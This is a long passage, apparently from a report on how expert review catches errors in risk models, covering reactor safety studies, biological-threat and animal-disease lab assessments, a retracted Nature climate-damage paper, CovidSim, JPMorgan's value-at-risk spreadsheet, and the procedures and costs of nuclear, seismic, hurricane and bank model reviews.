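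The critics were partly to blame. More than 1,800 pages of comments had arrived, and Lewis and colleagues complained that a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean anything written by anybody. Good criticism was easy to miss among the rest, and some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality".

The most bitter dispute was over whether Rasmussen's team had been honest. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, had obtained memos in which a team member described two ways to assess quality control at power plants. One was to look only for evidence that it worked, and the other was to examine the defects that inspectors had found. Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge of dishonesty because the team member had recommended the second approach, but they condemned the team for seriously considering the first at all. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this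 part of the review.

### The replies to the Lewis committee

The NRC accepted almost all of the criticism. In a statement to Congress, the agency's chairman withdrew the NRC's endorsement of the WASH-1400 summary and called the original peer review inadequate (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, and it told its staff to send the critical review to everyone known to have received WASH-1400. It also supported wider use of the study's method, as Lewis and colleagues had urged, and later set up standing procedures for reviewing such studies.

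EPRI, the research institute of the US electric utilities, agreed with Lewis and colleagues on most points but thought it could tell whether the study had overstated or understated the risk. It judged the average risk in WASH-1400 to be most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at the very worst too low by a factor of 4. It also thought the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13, which supported the critics. Yet *WASH-1400* (1981), a short paper that compared the study's predictions with operating experience, described EPRI as believing that the error bounds were "not necessarily" greatly understated.

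At the time, there was too little operating experience to settle the question. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years at the largest commercial plants and 2,000 on naval vessels, whose reactors might not be comparable. Even if core melts had been ten times as frequent as WASH-1400 estimated, there would have been about a one in three chance of none in 2,300 reactor-years. WASH-1400's estimate of about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year falls inside the range that Siu and colleagues calculated from the longer US record. EPRI's judgement would suggest dividing that estimate by 12, which puts it below the range and is some evidence against EPRI's view.

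The study's reputation later recovered. In March 1979, two months after the NRC's retreat, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small coolant leak and a series of human errors. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC was neglecting both. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, says the accident's causes restored the study's credibility. Bartel quotes Budnitz as calling the study's frequencies "more or less right" almost forty years after he helped to criticise it.

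None of this makes the review mistaken. Lewis and colleagues had said that the study identified the most important accidents well but estimated the uncertainty in its totals poorly. Three Mile Island confirmed the first point, but a frequency that turns out to be about right does not prove that it was known to within a factor of five.

### Ranking 28 biological weapons

In the second assessment, completed in 2006, the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 disease-causing agents, such as anthrax, by the risk that terrorists would use them. The assessment used an event tree with 17 steps, from the choice of an agent and a target through production and release. Specialists supplied probabilities for the steps, including the attackers' choices. A Monte Carlo simulation combined these probabilities with separate estimates of how many people would fall ill and die.

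The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The Council's committee included statisticians, decision analysts and specialists in infectious disease. It delivered an interim report in January 2007 and a final one in 2008. In the final report, the committee identified mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, and told the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. It also asked for documentation complete enough for other scientists to review the work.

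Its most important objection was that the event tree treated attackers' choices as chance events. Suppose, for example, that specialists give terrorists a 60% chance of choosing agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 40% chance of choosing agent B, which would kill 800. The expected toll of an attack is 920 deaths. A new vaccine would cut deaths from A to 100. If the 60% and 40% stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 380, and the vaccine saves 540 lives. But if the attackers learn of the vaccine and switch to B, the toll is 800, and the vaccine saves only 120.

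Event trees came from engineering, where it is usually safe to assume that installing a second valve won't change how the first one behaves. Attackers, however, may respond to a new defence. A microbiologist checking the death tolls for A and B would not have found this problem, because the tolls were correct. An event tree can still be useful here, since specialists can try to allow for the attackers' reaction when they give their probabilities. But they would have to give new probabilities for each defence under consideration, and the department wanted the assessment to help it choose between defences.

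The committee also objected that the department had rescaled the results so that they showed only each agent's risk relative to the others. If a new defence halved the risk from each of the 28 agents, the rescaled results would not change. They could help to decide which agent to tackle first, but not whether the whole programme was worth its cost.

A Monte Carlo simulation can be more complex than necessary for producing a ranking. If the draws are independent and the ranking depends only on averages, multiplying the average probabilities gives the same ranking in one pass. The simulation is still useful for showing how wide the uncertainty is.

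The department replied that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that it changed nothing. Even if the department was right about the arithmetic, it did not address the committee's objection about attackers, which concerned the design.

The two sides also disagreed about why the interim report was so much milder than the final one. The reason affects how much weight the final verdict deserves. Reviewers who become harsher because they have seen more of the calculations are giving better evidence than before. But if they have started judging the assessment against a different purpose, its builders have some reason to feel unfairly treated. A mild interim report can also mislead builders, who may take it as approval and carry on.

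### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

The Department of Homeland Security also produced the third assessment, for a laboratory it planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas, to study dangerous animal diseases. One of these is foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads so easily among cattle that one outbreak can close a country's export markets. Nearly a tenth of US cattle live within 200 miles of the site. Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risk and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

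The department's analysts listed ways the virus could escape, estimated how likely each was, and calculated how the virus would spread among herds and how much economic damage it would cause. Their 2010 results implied a nearly 70% chance that an escape would cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years. That corresponds to about 2.4% a year, or one outbreak in roughly 42 years. They estimated that an outbreak would cost between $9 billion and $50 billion.

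The Council's committee thought that the real risk could well be even higher than this estimate. It found that the analysts had not fully accounted for routine work with large infected animals, such as cleaning their rooms, or for the dangers of diseases that also infect people.

The department changed the laboratory's design and, in a new assessment in 2012, estimated a 0.11% chance of an outbreak over 50 years. The estimated annual risk had fallen from about 1 in 42 to about 1 in 45,000, a reduction of more than a thousandfold in two years. Better filters and stronger walls could account for some of the reduction, but one that large also requires very low probabilities for failures that a new design does not remove, such as a worker skipping a step.

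A second Council committee thought the new assessment better than the first in many respects but still inadequate as a basis for judging the risk. The analysts had made three mistakes that could make the laboratory look safer than it was. They used human error rates that were too optimistic and lacked support, underestimated how much infectious material would be available to escape, and mishandled the dependencies between failures.

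Wrongly treating failures as unrelated can by itself cause much of such a drop. For the control rods in the Reactor Safety Study, almost forty years earlier, assuming unrelated failures gave a figure a million times lower than allowing for a shared cause.

The government went ahead with the laboratory, which held its opening ceremony in 2023. Neither figure has been fairly tested. Even if the 2010 estimate were right, there would be a greater than 75% chance of no outbreak in ten years of full operation.

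### What each finding required

In all three cases the committees found a mixture of plain mistakes and faults that lay between fields.

| Finding | Who could find it |
|---|---|
| Strontium-90 above the drinking-water limit | Anyone with the report and a calculator |
| Square-root method for the control rods | A statistician |
| Relief valves treated as failing at random | A statistician and an engineer who knew the valves |
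| Earthquakes dismissed as a cause of core melts | A seismologist and a structural engineer |
| Only one theory of radiation and cancer | A radiation biologist |
| Attackers who never adapt | A decision analyst and a specialist in terrorism |
| Rescaled results that hide the total risk | Someone who had to use them for a decision |
| Escape routes missing from the laboratory assessment | People who work with large infected animals |
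| Optimistic rates of human error in the laboratory | A specialist in human error and someone who has worked in one |

About half of these findings required only one person with the right training, who was either missing from the team or had not looked at the relevant page. The rest required two kinds of knowledge and did the most to change what the assessment could be used for. For example, the failure to account for attackers adapting affected every decision about defences, while the strontium error affected one paragraph.

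The Lewis committee shows that a mixed group can find such faults without including every relevant discipline. Its members spotted the problem with the cancer estimates by asking biologists whether they agreed. But they could not resolve it, and on human error they could offer little beyond other people's impressions. Knowing that experts in a field disagree is often enough for a reviewer to widen an error range, but correcting the central estimate requires someone from that field.

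These cases can't show how common such errors are. Two of the three assessments came from the same department, and WASH-1400 went to a committee because a congressman already distrusted its summary. If US agencies had produced a hundred assessments of similar size and only these three had gone to outside committees, serious faults in all three would be compatible with any rate of faulty assessments from 3% to 100%. The same problem affects cases in which errors were found only after a journal had published a model or a bank had used it.

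No one gave the same assessments to a committee from a single field. Seven statisticians might have found most of what the Lewis committee found, or they might have concentrated on the square roots and not asked about the compressed air.

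## Errors found after a model was published or in use

Journal referees or an employer's own reviewers approve most risk models, without review by a committee like Lewis's. Any errors these reviewers miss stay in the model while people use it, until someone checks it again. Later checks found such errors in an estimate of climate damage published in *Nature*, an epidemic simulation at Imperial College London and a measure of trading risk at JPMorgan.

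### One country's accounts in a global estimate

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They measured how past changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth, and projected those effects forward. They found that world income in 2050 would be 19% lower than without further climate change. With high emissions, the loss in 2100 would be 62%, about three times earlier estimates.

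The study used data from 83 countries, according to AFP, and divided each into smaller regions. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports and were converted at market exchange rates, when the conversion should have allowed for local prices. Later figures came from the national statistics agency. Where the two series met, the country's economy appeared to shrink by almost 90% in 2000. World Bank figures for the past 40 years show no fall greater than 0.2%. Like the Mars orbiter's mismatched units of force, this was an interface fault, because the two series used "dollar" in different senses.

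A country as small as Uzbekistan could change a global result because regression estimates the effects of climate by minimizing the sum of squared prediction errors. If the prediction for an ordinary region's growth is off by 5 percentage points, a false collapse that differs from the prediction by 90 adds (90 ÷ 5)², or 324, times as much to that sum. With 20 regions in the country, the false collapse would count as much as 6,480 ordinary observations, in a dataset of roughly 35,000. Any chance correlation between Uzbekistan's weather and the false collapse could then appear to be an effect of climate.

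Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the fault by removing one country at a time and rerunning the analysis. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports that removing any country but one changed the answer only slightly.

| Version | Income loss by 2050 | Income loss by 2100, high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 19% | 62% |
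| Same method without Uzbekistan | 6% | 23% |
| Authors' revision, with new data and a changed method | 17% | PIK's summaries give no figure |

One of *Nature*'s referees wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results", because they seemed too large, but approved the paper after an exchange with the authors. Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, estimated that the test that would have justified this doubt would take about a day's work, mostly computer time. *Nature* corrected the article in July 2024 because rows of data had been printed as decimals instead of percentage points, but the Uzbek figures stayed in.

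### Regions counted as separate evidence

The second fault would have existed even with perfect data. Kotz and his co-authors split countries into regions, which gave them about twenty times as many observations, but their method treated the regions as unrelated. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, used their public data and code to test this assumption. He measured how closely the growth left unexplained by the regression moved together in different places. Between two regions of the same country, the average correlation was 0.65.

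If 20 regions all have a correlation of 0.65 with one another, their average carries about as much information as 1.5 independent regions:

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

For an effect that hits a whole country at once, an error range that assumes 20 independent regions is therefore nearly four times too narrow. The exact factor depends on how much the weather differs within a country. Kotz and his co-authors had allowed for correlation only between different years in the same region, where Schötz found almost none (0.03).

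When Schötz allowed for the correlation within countries, average temperature, the study's most important variable, no longer had a statistically significant effect. The original study had found that the damage under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049. In the corrected version, that date moved beyond 2100. Adding all the climate variables had only raised the share of the variation in growth that the regression explained from 25.5% to 29.1%.

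The Uzbek data changed the central estimate, whereas correcting this fault only widens the range around it. A referee could have checked thoroughly for either problem and still missed the other.

### Seventeen per cent or six

The researchers accepted both criticisms and published a revision in August 2025, on the day the first criticism appeared. They corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a control for long-term economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. According to PIK, the median loss in 2050 fell from 18.8% to 17.4%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the yearly damage at mid-century at $32 trillion, about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. The original estimate was $38 trillion, about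 six times the cost. *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (St. John, 2025) reports that the probability that damages would exceed costs fell from 99% to 91%.

Hsiang objected that the researchers had changed the set-up of the experiment and got the answer they wanted. They replied that the new controls made the estimates more robust, and their tests without Uzbekistan now gave results inside the main range. But they chose to control for trends after they knew what the original method gave without Uzbekistan. The closeness of 17% to 19% is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was sound, even though the control may well be right.

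The 500-kilometre limit is harder to defend. The authors say that correlations fade with distance. Schötz's figures show that they mostly follow borders:

| Pairs of regions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same country, under 1,000 km apart | 0.65 |
| Same country, over 1,000 km apart | 0.66 |
| Different countries, under 1,000 km apart | 0.17 |
| Different countries, over 1,000 km apart | −0.02 |

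Correlation fades with distance when all pairs of regions are pooled, because distant regions are more often in different countries. Within a large country, it does not fade. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision "still ignores many strong correlations" between regions in the same economic zone. The authors also published ranges calculated with regions grouped by country, as he had suggested, but not as their main result.

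Other objections concern the study's design and still apply when Uzbekistan is removed from the data. Hopper pointed out that in the study a change in temperature hurts growth as much seven years later as it does at first, and that adding up these repeated effects produces most of the damage. A 1% loss repeated every year for ten years adds up to 10%, whereas a 1% loss that halves each year adds up to about 2%. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) objects that the regression lets the effect of warming depend on how hot a place already is, but leaves out the level of temperature as a separate variable.

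*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In a statement through PIK (2025), they maintained that three conclusions still agreed with the wider literature: climate change does substantial economic harm, the harm outweighs the cost of ambitious action, and the worst-affected countries are the poorest and have contributed least to the problem. The EDHEC Climate Institute reports in *Climate economics isn’t broken* that its own estimates, from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude as the study's.

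That is fair support for the first conclusion, but 6% and 17% are of the same order of magnitude too, so it doesn't settle which is nearer. The second conclusion depends on the size of the loss. If dollar damages shrink in proportion when the loss falls from 19% to 6%, they drop from six times the cost of limiting warming to about twice. The comparison would still favour action, but a moderate error in either the damages or the cost could reverse it. According to the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the field, correcting the Uzbek data also left the projected damage statistically indistinguishable from zero throughout the century.

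### Central banks and the retracted estimate

Critics found the errors quickly, but *Nature* was slow to publish their critiques. According to Pielke's *Too Big to Fail*, Schötz sent his on 8 May 2024, three weeks after the study appeared, to the journal, which published it 15 months later. Hsiang's team submitted theirs that September and waited almost 11 months. Pielke suspects the journal of holding the critiques back until the authors had a revision ready. Journals commonly give authors time to reply, which might explain the matching dates, but readers still went months without the criticism.

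In the meantime the estimate entered official use. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate change. The November 2024 edition (NGFS, 2024) used a new damage function based on the study, and projected losses rose significantly. According to Pielke, *Nature* had put a public warning on the article two days before the announcement. He also lists the US Congressional Budget Office, the OECD, the World Bank and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility among the estimate's users.

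After the critiques came out, the NGFS told users that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results". This was true of the revision, which nobody had yet refereed, but a bank that read only this notice would not have learned of the 6%. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind when applying the affected results. The short-term scenarios and those that cover only the cost of moving away from fossil fuels don't use the estimate.

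The NGFS promised that its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, would use a new method and that an independent scientific committee would advise on them. Its publications from April to late October 2026 include no new long-term set. PIK's *NGFS VI* lists the update as one of the institute's own projects, so the committee's independence will matter. The authors plan to resubmit their paper but would not give a date when they retracted it.

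### CovidSim's code and CovidSim's inputs

CovidSim simulates an epidemic person by person as it spreads through households, schools and workplaces. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial built it for influenza, and *Nature* published results from earlier versions in 2005 and 2006. On 16 March 2020, in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues used it to project about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. Milder measures might halve the deaths, but patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. The British government ordered a lockdown a week later.

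Outsiders could not see the code until late April, when Imperial released a version that professional programmers had helped to tidy. Ferguson had described the original as thousands of lines of undocumented C code. Software engineers complained that it had few tests and was nearly impossible to read. They also found that two runs could give different results even with the same random seed, the number meant to fix every chance event in a run.

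This fault is serious for anyone debugging the program, because they can't tell whether an edit caused a change in the output. It does less harm to the projections. Researchers average many runs, each simulating one possible epidemic, so an unplanned change in the random draws just produces a different possible epidemic and need not bias the average. The critics could fairly answer that code this tangled might hide another fault that does bias it.

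Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the public code and reported in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-010* (2020) that it reproduced Report 9's results, with differences mostly under 5%. Physicists at Edinburgh also reproduced the results in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020), and showed that adding school closures to other measures could postpone deaths and raise the eventual total. Reproducing the numbers is evidence that they weren't an accident of bad software, but it can't show that the inputs or the design were right, because the same program with the same inputs should repeat its own mistakes.

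*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of the program's inputs by a team of mathematicians and computational scientists. The team narrowed the program's 940 parameters to the 19 that most influenced the results. The program could amplify uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. Three of them accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the results: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The average number of deaths over thousands of runs of a lockdown scenario was about twice the figure in Report 9.

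None of this work existed when the government chose a lockdown, and the code complaints would probably have made the least difference to that choice. Report 9 assumed that each infected person would at first infect about 2.4 others, and that 0.9% of those infected would die. In the simplest textbook account of an epidemic that nobody tries to slow, the share of people who catch the virus, z, solves z = 1 − e^(−2.4z), which gives about 88%. The simulation itself predicted 81%. With the textbook share and 66 million people:

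66 million × 0.88 × 0.009 ≈ 520,000 deaths

A calculation done by hand comes within about 3% of the simulation's main result. The simulation also shows overcrowding by a factor of eight, so coding errors could put that figure considerably off without changing the conclusion that there would be overcrowding.

The sensitivity analysis would have mattered more, because a minister who wanted to know how many people would die during a lockdown, or when it could safely end, needed a range of forecasts. The three main inputs were poorly known in March 2020. A doubled forecast would have been a reason to distrust any single curve, but it would not have weakened the case for acting. Like most sensitivity analyses, this one varied only the inputs, so it could not reveal a route of infection that the simulation left out.

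### A halved risk figure at JPMorgan

In January 2012 a London team in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. The bank limited such positions partly by their value at risk, the loss a portfolio is not expected to exceed on 95% of days. The office had exceeded its limit and caused the whole bank to exceed its own. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase while the office waited for a new method of calculating value at risk.

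After JPMorgan's Model Review Group approved a new risk model on 30 January 2012, the Chief Investment Office's value at risk dropped from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. This put the traders back within their limit without having sold anything, and they then enlarged their positions. The portfolio lost about $400 million on 10 April alone, and total losses passed $6 billion.

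The bank told its side in the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013). The new calculation ran through a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was meant to express the change in a rate as a share of the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the two versions give:

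Intended: 10 ÷ 105 ≈ 9.5%

Actual: 10 ÷ 210 ≈ 4.8%

This formula halved every change it processed, so the portfolio appeared less volatile than it was. The task force could not work out how much of the drop in value at risk the error caused, because the new method differed from the old one in other ways and the error may not have affected every contract.

The reviewers had noticed that the spreadsheets depended on manual work and were prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office never did. The reviewers asked for only a limited comparison of the model's output with past profits and losses, and did not question the results closely. The man who built the model worked for the office whose risk it measured and had never built a value-at-risk model before. The task force found evidence that the reviewers had hurried under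 pressure from the office, and thought this may have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws. Federal guidance on validating bank models had been in place for nine months at the time.

The reviewers may never have seen the faulty formula, because the task force could not establish when it entered the spreadsheet. If someone introduced it in February, an inspection in January could not have caught it, but automation or a second check once the model was running might have. The Senate's investigators also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers disregarded or raised those limits too. An accurate value at risk might therefore not have stopped the trades, although it would have removed one excuse.

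Bank staff re-examined the model in May, after the losses had mounted. JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The division error was found after that decision.

### Who found the errors, and how soon

| Error | Time to discovery | Data and code | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan's accounts | Under 5 months from publication | Public | Three climate economists |
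| Correlated regions | 3 weeks from publication | Public | One climate researcher, at PIK and the Technical University of Munich |
| CovidSim's repeated runs | Years from first use, but weeks from release | Private until April 2020 | Programmers |
| CovidSim's sensitivity to its inputs | 11 months from Report 9 to journal publication | Public, but needed heavy computing | Mathematicians and computational scientists |
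| JPMorgan's spreadsheet | Over 3 months from approval | Private | The bank's own staff |

Access seems to have mattered more than the number of disciplines. Schötz found that the regions were correlated without the help of a panel, and Hsiang and his students criticised work in their own field. A single outsider working from published code wrote the best-known critique of the AI 2027 forecast. Nobody outside JPMorgan could have done the same there, and the staff who could have checked the formula looked closely only after the bank had lost money. These cases suggest that a serious error can be found without a large cross-disciplinary review.

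Errors found by lone critics are a poor guide to how many serious errors need a multidisciplinary team to find them, because they will include few faults that require, say, a toxicologist and an economist to compare definitions. In the climate dispute, for example, one person could prove that the regions were correlated. But working out how long a hot year continues to depress an economy requires knowledge of farms, factories and investment as well as statistics, and can't be done by removing countries from a dataset one at a time.

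## Standing review procedures and what they cost

Some industries review risk models routinely instead of waiting for a critic to find a fault. In the United States, such reviews are standard for nuclear plants, the earthquake studies those plants rely on, Florida hurricane insurance and large banks. They differ mainly in when the reviewers start work and who can reject a model.

### Two weeks on a reactor's risk assessment

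US nuclear utilities have used PRA widely since the Reactor Safety Study, often to support requests to change their operating licences. A standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS) sets out what a plant's PRA must contain and requires a peer review of it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, wrote a guide to these reviews. Anderson (2018) attached a draft of the guide, with NRC staff comments in the margins, to an email to the NRC titled *Execution of the subset of issues from the standard important to TSTF-505*. The NRC endorsed a later version in 2020.

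Under the draft, the utility grades its own PRA against each of the standard's detailed requirements and lists the documents that support each grade. It then asks an outside organiser, such as a plant owners' group, to arrange the review. A full review needs five to eight people. The leader should have at least ten years' experience in nuclear PRA, and members should normally have helped build or manage a PRA of the same type. The utility sets the scope, decides what material to send and approves every reviewer.

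The reviewers spend about a week reading and then a week at the plant. They question the people who built the PRA and can ask them to rerun it with a different assumption. They also walk around the plant, where they can check whether a sprinkler that the fire calculation relies on exists. Groups of two or three examine each requirement, and the whole team then agrees on a grade.

The team records faults as "findings" and lesser points as "suggestions", and includes any dissenting opinion in its report. The utility hears the results each day and comments on the draft report. The final version generally remains the utility's confidential property.

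The reviewers cannot stop a utility from using its PRA, but the NRC can refuse a licence change that depends on it. If the review records don't show that a requirement has been met, NRC staff generally ask the utility for more information.

NRC (2014) noted that there was still no explicit guidance on how to close a finding, about fifteen years after these reviews began. A joint working group then drew up a procedure for independent reviewers to check repairs, and NRC staff set out what they expected of those reviewers' qualifications and records. In 2019 the NRC reported that some utilities were mixing these checks with new peer reviews of parts they had changed. The two have different purposes, and when a utility repairs a fault by adopting a new method, someone has to check both that the fault is gone and that the new method is sound.

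Utilities spend large sums fixing findings, so the reviews clearly lead to changes. It is hard to tell how much the reviews have improved PRAs overall, because there seem to be no public figures on how many findings there were or how much they changed the risk estimates. In a comment on the draft, the NRC pointed out that there was no mechanism for collecting and reporting inconsistencies across reviews.

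### A panel that follows an earthquake study

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each produced a large study of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States, and their estimates for the same nuclear sites were very different. The studies' sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better method. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis committee, chaired it. In 1997 the committee concluded that many of the difficulties came more from how such studies gathered and combined expert judgement than from the seismology.

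A SSHAC study aims to produce a probability distribution that covers the full range of technically defensible views. The guidelines describe four levels of effort:

| Level | How the study gathers and combines views |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews the data and publications and judges the range of defensible views |
| 2 | The team also contacts specialists, including those who support rival theories |
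| 3 | The team brings these specialists together in a series of workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or groups each make their own assessment, and a facilitator combines them |

A Level 3 study usually has three workshops. At the first, specialists identify the available data and the questions that matter most to the result. At the second, supporters of rival theories present their cases and question one another. The study team then builds a preliminary model and, at the third workshop, examines which of its choices most affect the calculated hazard.

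At Levels 3 and 4, a review panel follows the study from the start. It reads the plan, attends the workshops and sends written comments while the team can still act on them. The panel examines both the science and the procedure, including whether the team considered rival theories fairly. It then reviews the draft report and writes a closing letter. The panel can withhold its endorsement, but the regulator decides whether to accept the results.

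This arrangement is well suited to finding errors in background theory because a SSHAC team must look for dissenting specialists, and the panel can object if the team doesn't.

In 2013 the industry asked the NRC to approve EPRI's updated model of how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. It submitted the draft on 31 January and wanted approval by 27 February, so NRC staff would have had to rely heavily on the work of an independent review panel. The NRC recorded that EPRI had used more data, carried out field investigations and addressed the panel's concerns. This shows that a panel can affect a study, but there seems to be no figure for how much this one changed the estimates.

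### Five disciplines in one room in Florida

To build a hurricane loss model, meteorologists simulate storms and winds, engineers estimate the damage to buildings, and actuaries turn the damage into insurance losses. In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, Florida set up a commission to review these models.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Members* (2025) lists a statistician, actuaries, a structural engineer, an insurance finance expert and the state's insurance consumer advocate. *Commission Members* (March 2023) also lists a meteorologist, and *Commission Members* (October 2023) lists a specialist in computer system design. A separate Professional Team does the detailed checking and covers meteorology, structural engineering, statistics, actuarial science and computer science.

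The modelling company or university first submits documents showing how its model meets the standards of the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. The Commission lists deficiencies, and the Professional Team sends questions before it visits. The Commission's letter to Florida International University (2023) sets out the order of the visit. The Professional Team opens with a briefing, and the model's builders then explain in detail what is new. The team then reviews the standards one by one, starting with the builders' answers to its earlier questions.

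The letter also required the builders to present their material so that the whole team could read it at the same time. This makes interface errors easier to find. If an engineer's damage curve uses three-second gusts but the meteorologist's component produces one-minute averages, both specialists are in the room and can notice the mismatch.

The Professional Team reports to the Commission, which votes on whether the model meets the standards. Under the Florida Statutes, insurers must use the Commission's findings when they file their rates, with limited exceptions, but state insurance regulators make the final decision on the rates.

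The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology made 52 on-site reviews in its first twelve years. Some models need a second visit. According to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2019), the team spent three days on the university's model in February 2019 and returned for two more in April. The first visit had therefore left something to verify, but a second visit alone doesn't show that the loss estimates changed.

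### Banks and the revised guidance

In most large banks, the people who review models work for the same organisation as the people who build them. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, tried to make this work through "effective challenge" in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They wanted reviewers to have expertise, enough influence to get faults fixed, and incentives to find them, for example through their pay.

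Under the 2011 guidance, staff with no stake in a model's approval examined its design, data and code, normally before the bank first used it. They recorded their findings and could take them to senior managers. If the faults were serious, the bank was not supposed to use the model, except under very tight limits. If the bank couldn't fix the faults within the model's framework, it was supposed to reject the model. After this initial examination, the bank reviewed each model at least once a year.

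A reviewer without influence can find an error and fail to get it corrected. In 2012 Britain's transport department had to abandon its award of a £9 billion rail franchise because of errors in its calculations. Outside advisers had spotted some of the mistakes, but there was no formal way to escalate them. The failure cost taxpayers more than £50 million.

US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version keeps effective challenge, but the Federal Reserve and other agencies state that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no fixed yearly review and replaces the instruction to reject a badly flawed model with a suggestion to consider adjusting or redeveloping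 it.

It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the change, said that regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems. Regulators still expect banks to manage the risks of these systems but have not yet issued specific guidance on validating them.

The 2011 guidance proposed judging reviewers' influence by a record of cases where their findings changed a model or its use, which is a good test. Banks may keep such records internally, but there is no public tally of how many models they have rejected or corrected. The best-documented case is JPMorgan's failure in 2012, and failures are more likely than successes to become public.

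### What the reviews cost

The clearest figures come from the nuclear industry. In December 2012 Bradley (2012), in *NEI Comments on Fukushima Near-Term Task Force Recommendation 1*, told the NRC that it had greatly underestimated the cost of PRAs. The attached *PRA Cost Summary* gave these ranges for a plant, presumably in dollars:

| Type of PRA | Building it | Peer review | Fixing the findings |
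|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events, such as equipment failures | 600,000–4,000,000 | 90,000–150,000 | 75,000–250,000 |
| Fire | 1,500,000–4,000,000 | 350,000–625,000 | 130,000–500,000 |
| Earthquake | 1,500,000–3,500,000 | 150,000–250,000 | 200,000–250,000 |

The midpoints of the ranges add up to about $7.6 million to build all three, $0.8 million to review them and $0.7 million to fix what the reviewers found. Review costs about 11% as much as building, and review and repairs together cost about 20% as much.

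The NEI had a reason to quote high figures because it was arguing against options that would require more use of PRA. Bradley described the costs as based on experience, but the figures for fixing earthquake PRAs were estimates, since no plant had yet received a final review report. The top of the range for fire reviews includes the cost of extra documentation that some plants had to prepare.

The staffing in NEI's guide provides a check on the internal-events figure. Five to eight reviewers working for two weeks comes to 50 to 80 person-days. If the smaller team costs $90,000 and the larger $150,000, each person-day costs a little under $1,900. That rate is plausible for experienced consultants, but it leaves little for writing the report or for the utility's own staff time.

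The figures for the other procedures are less complete:

| Procedure | Time | Cost in money |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear PRA peer review | One week of reading and one week on site, plus reporting | $90,000–$625,000 for each type of PRA |
| SSHAC Level 3 study | Several years for a large regional study, with the panel involved throughout | No figure found |
| Florida hurricane model review | Three or four days on site, sometimes with a second visit | No figure found |
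| US bank model validation | Varies by model; at least one review a year under the 2011 guidance | No figure found |

One large SSHAC study, of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, ran from 2008 to 2011. Its length shows how long a panel must remain available, but not how many days the panel's members worked, because most of the time went into building the model.

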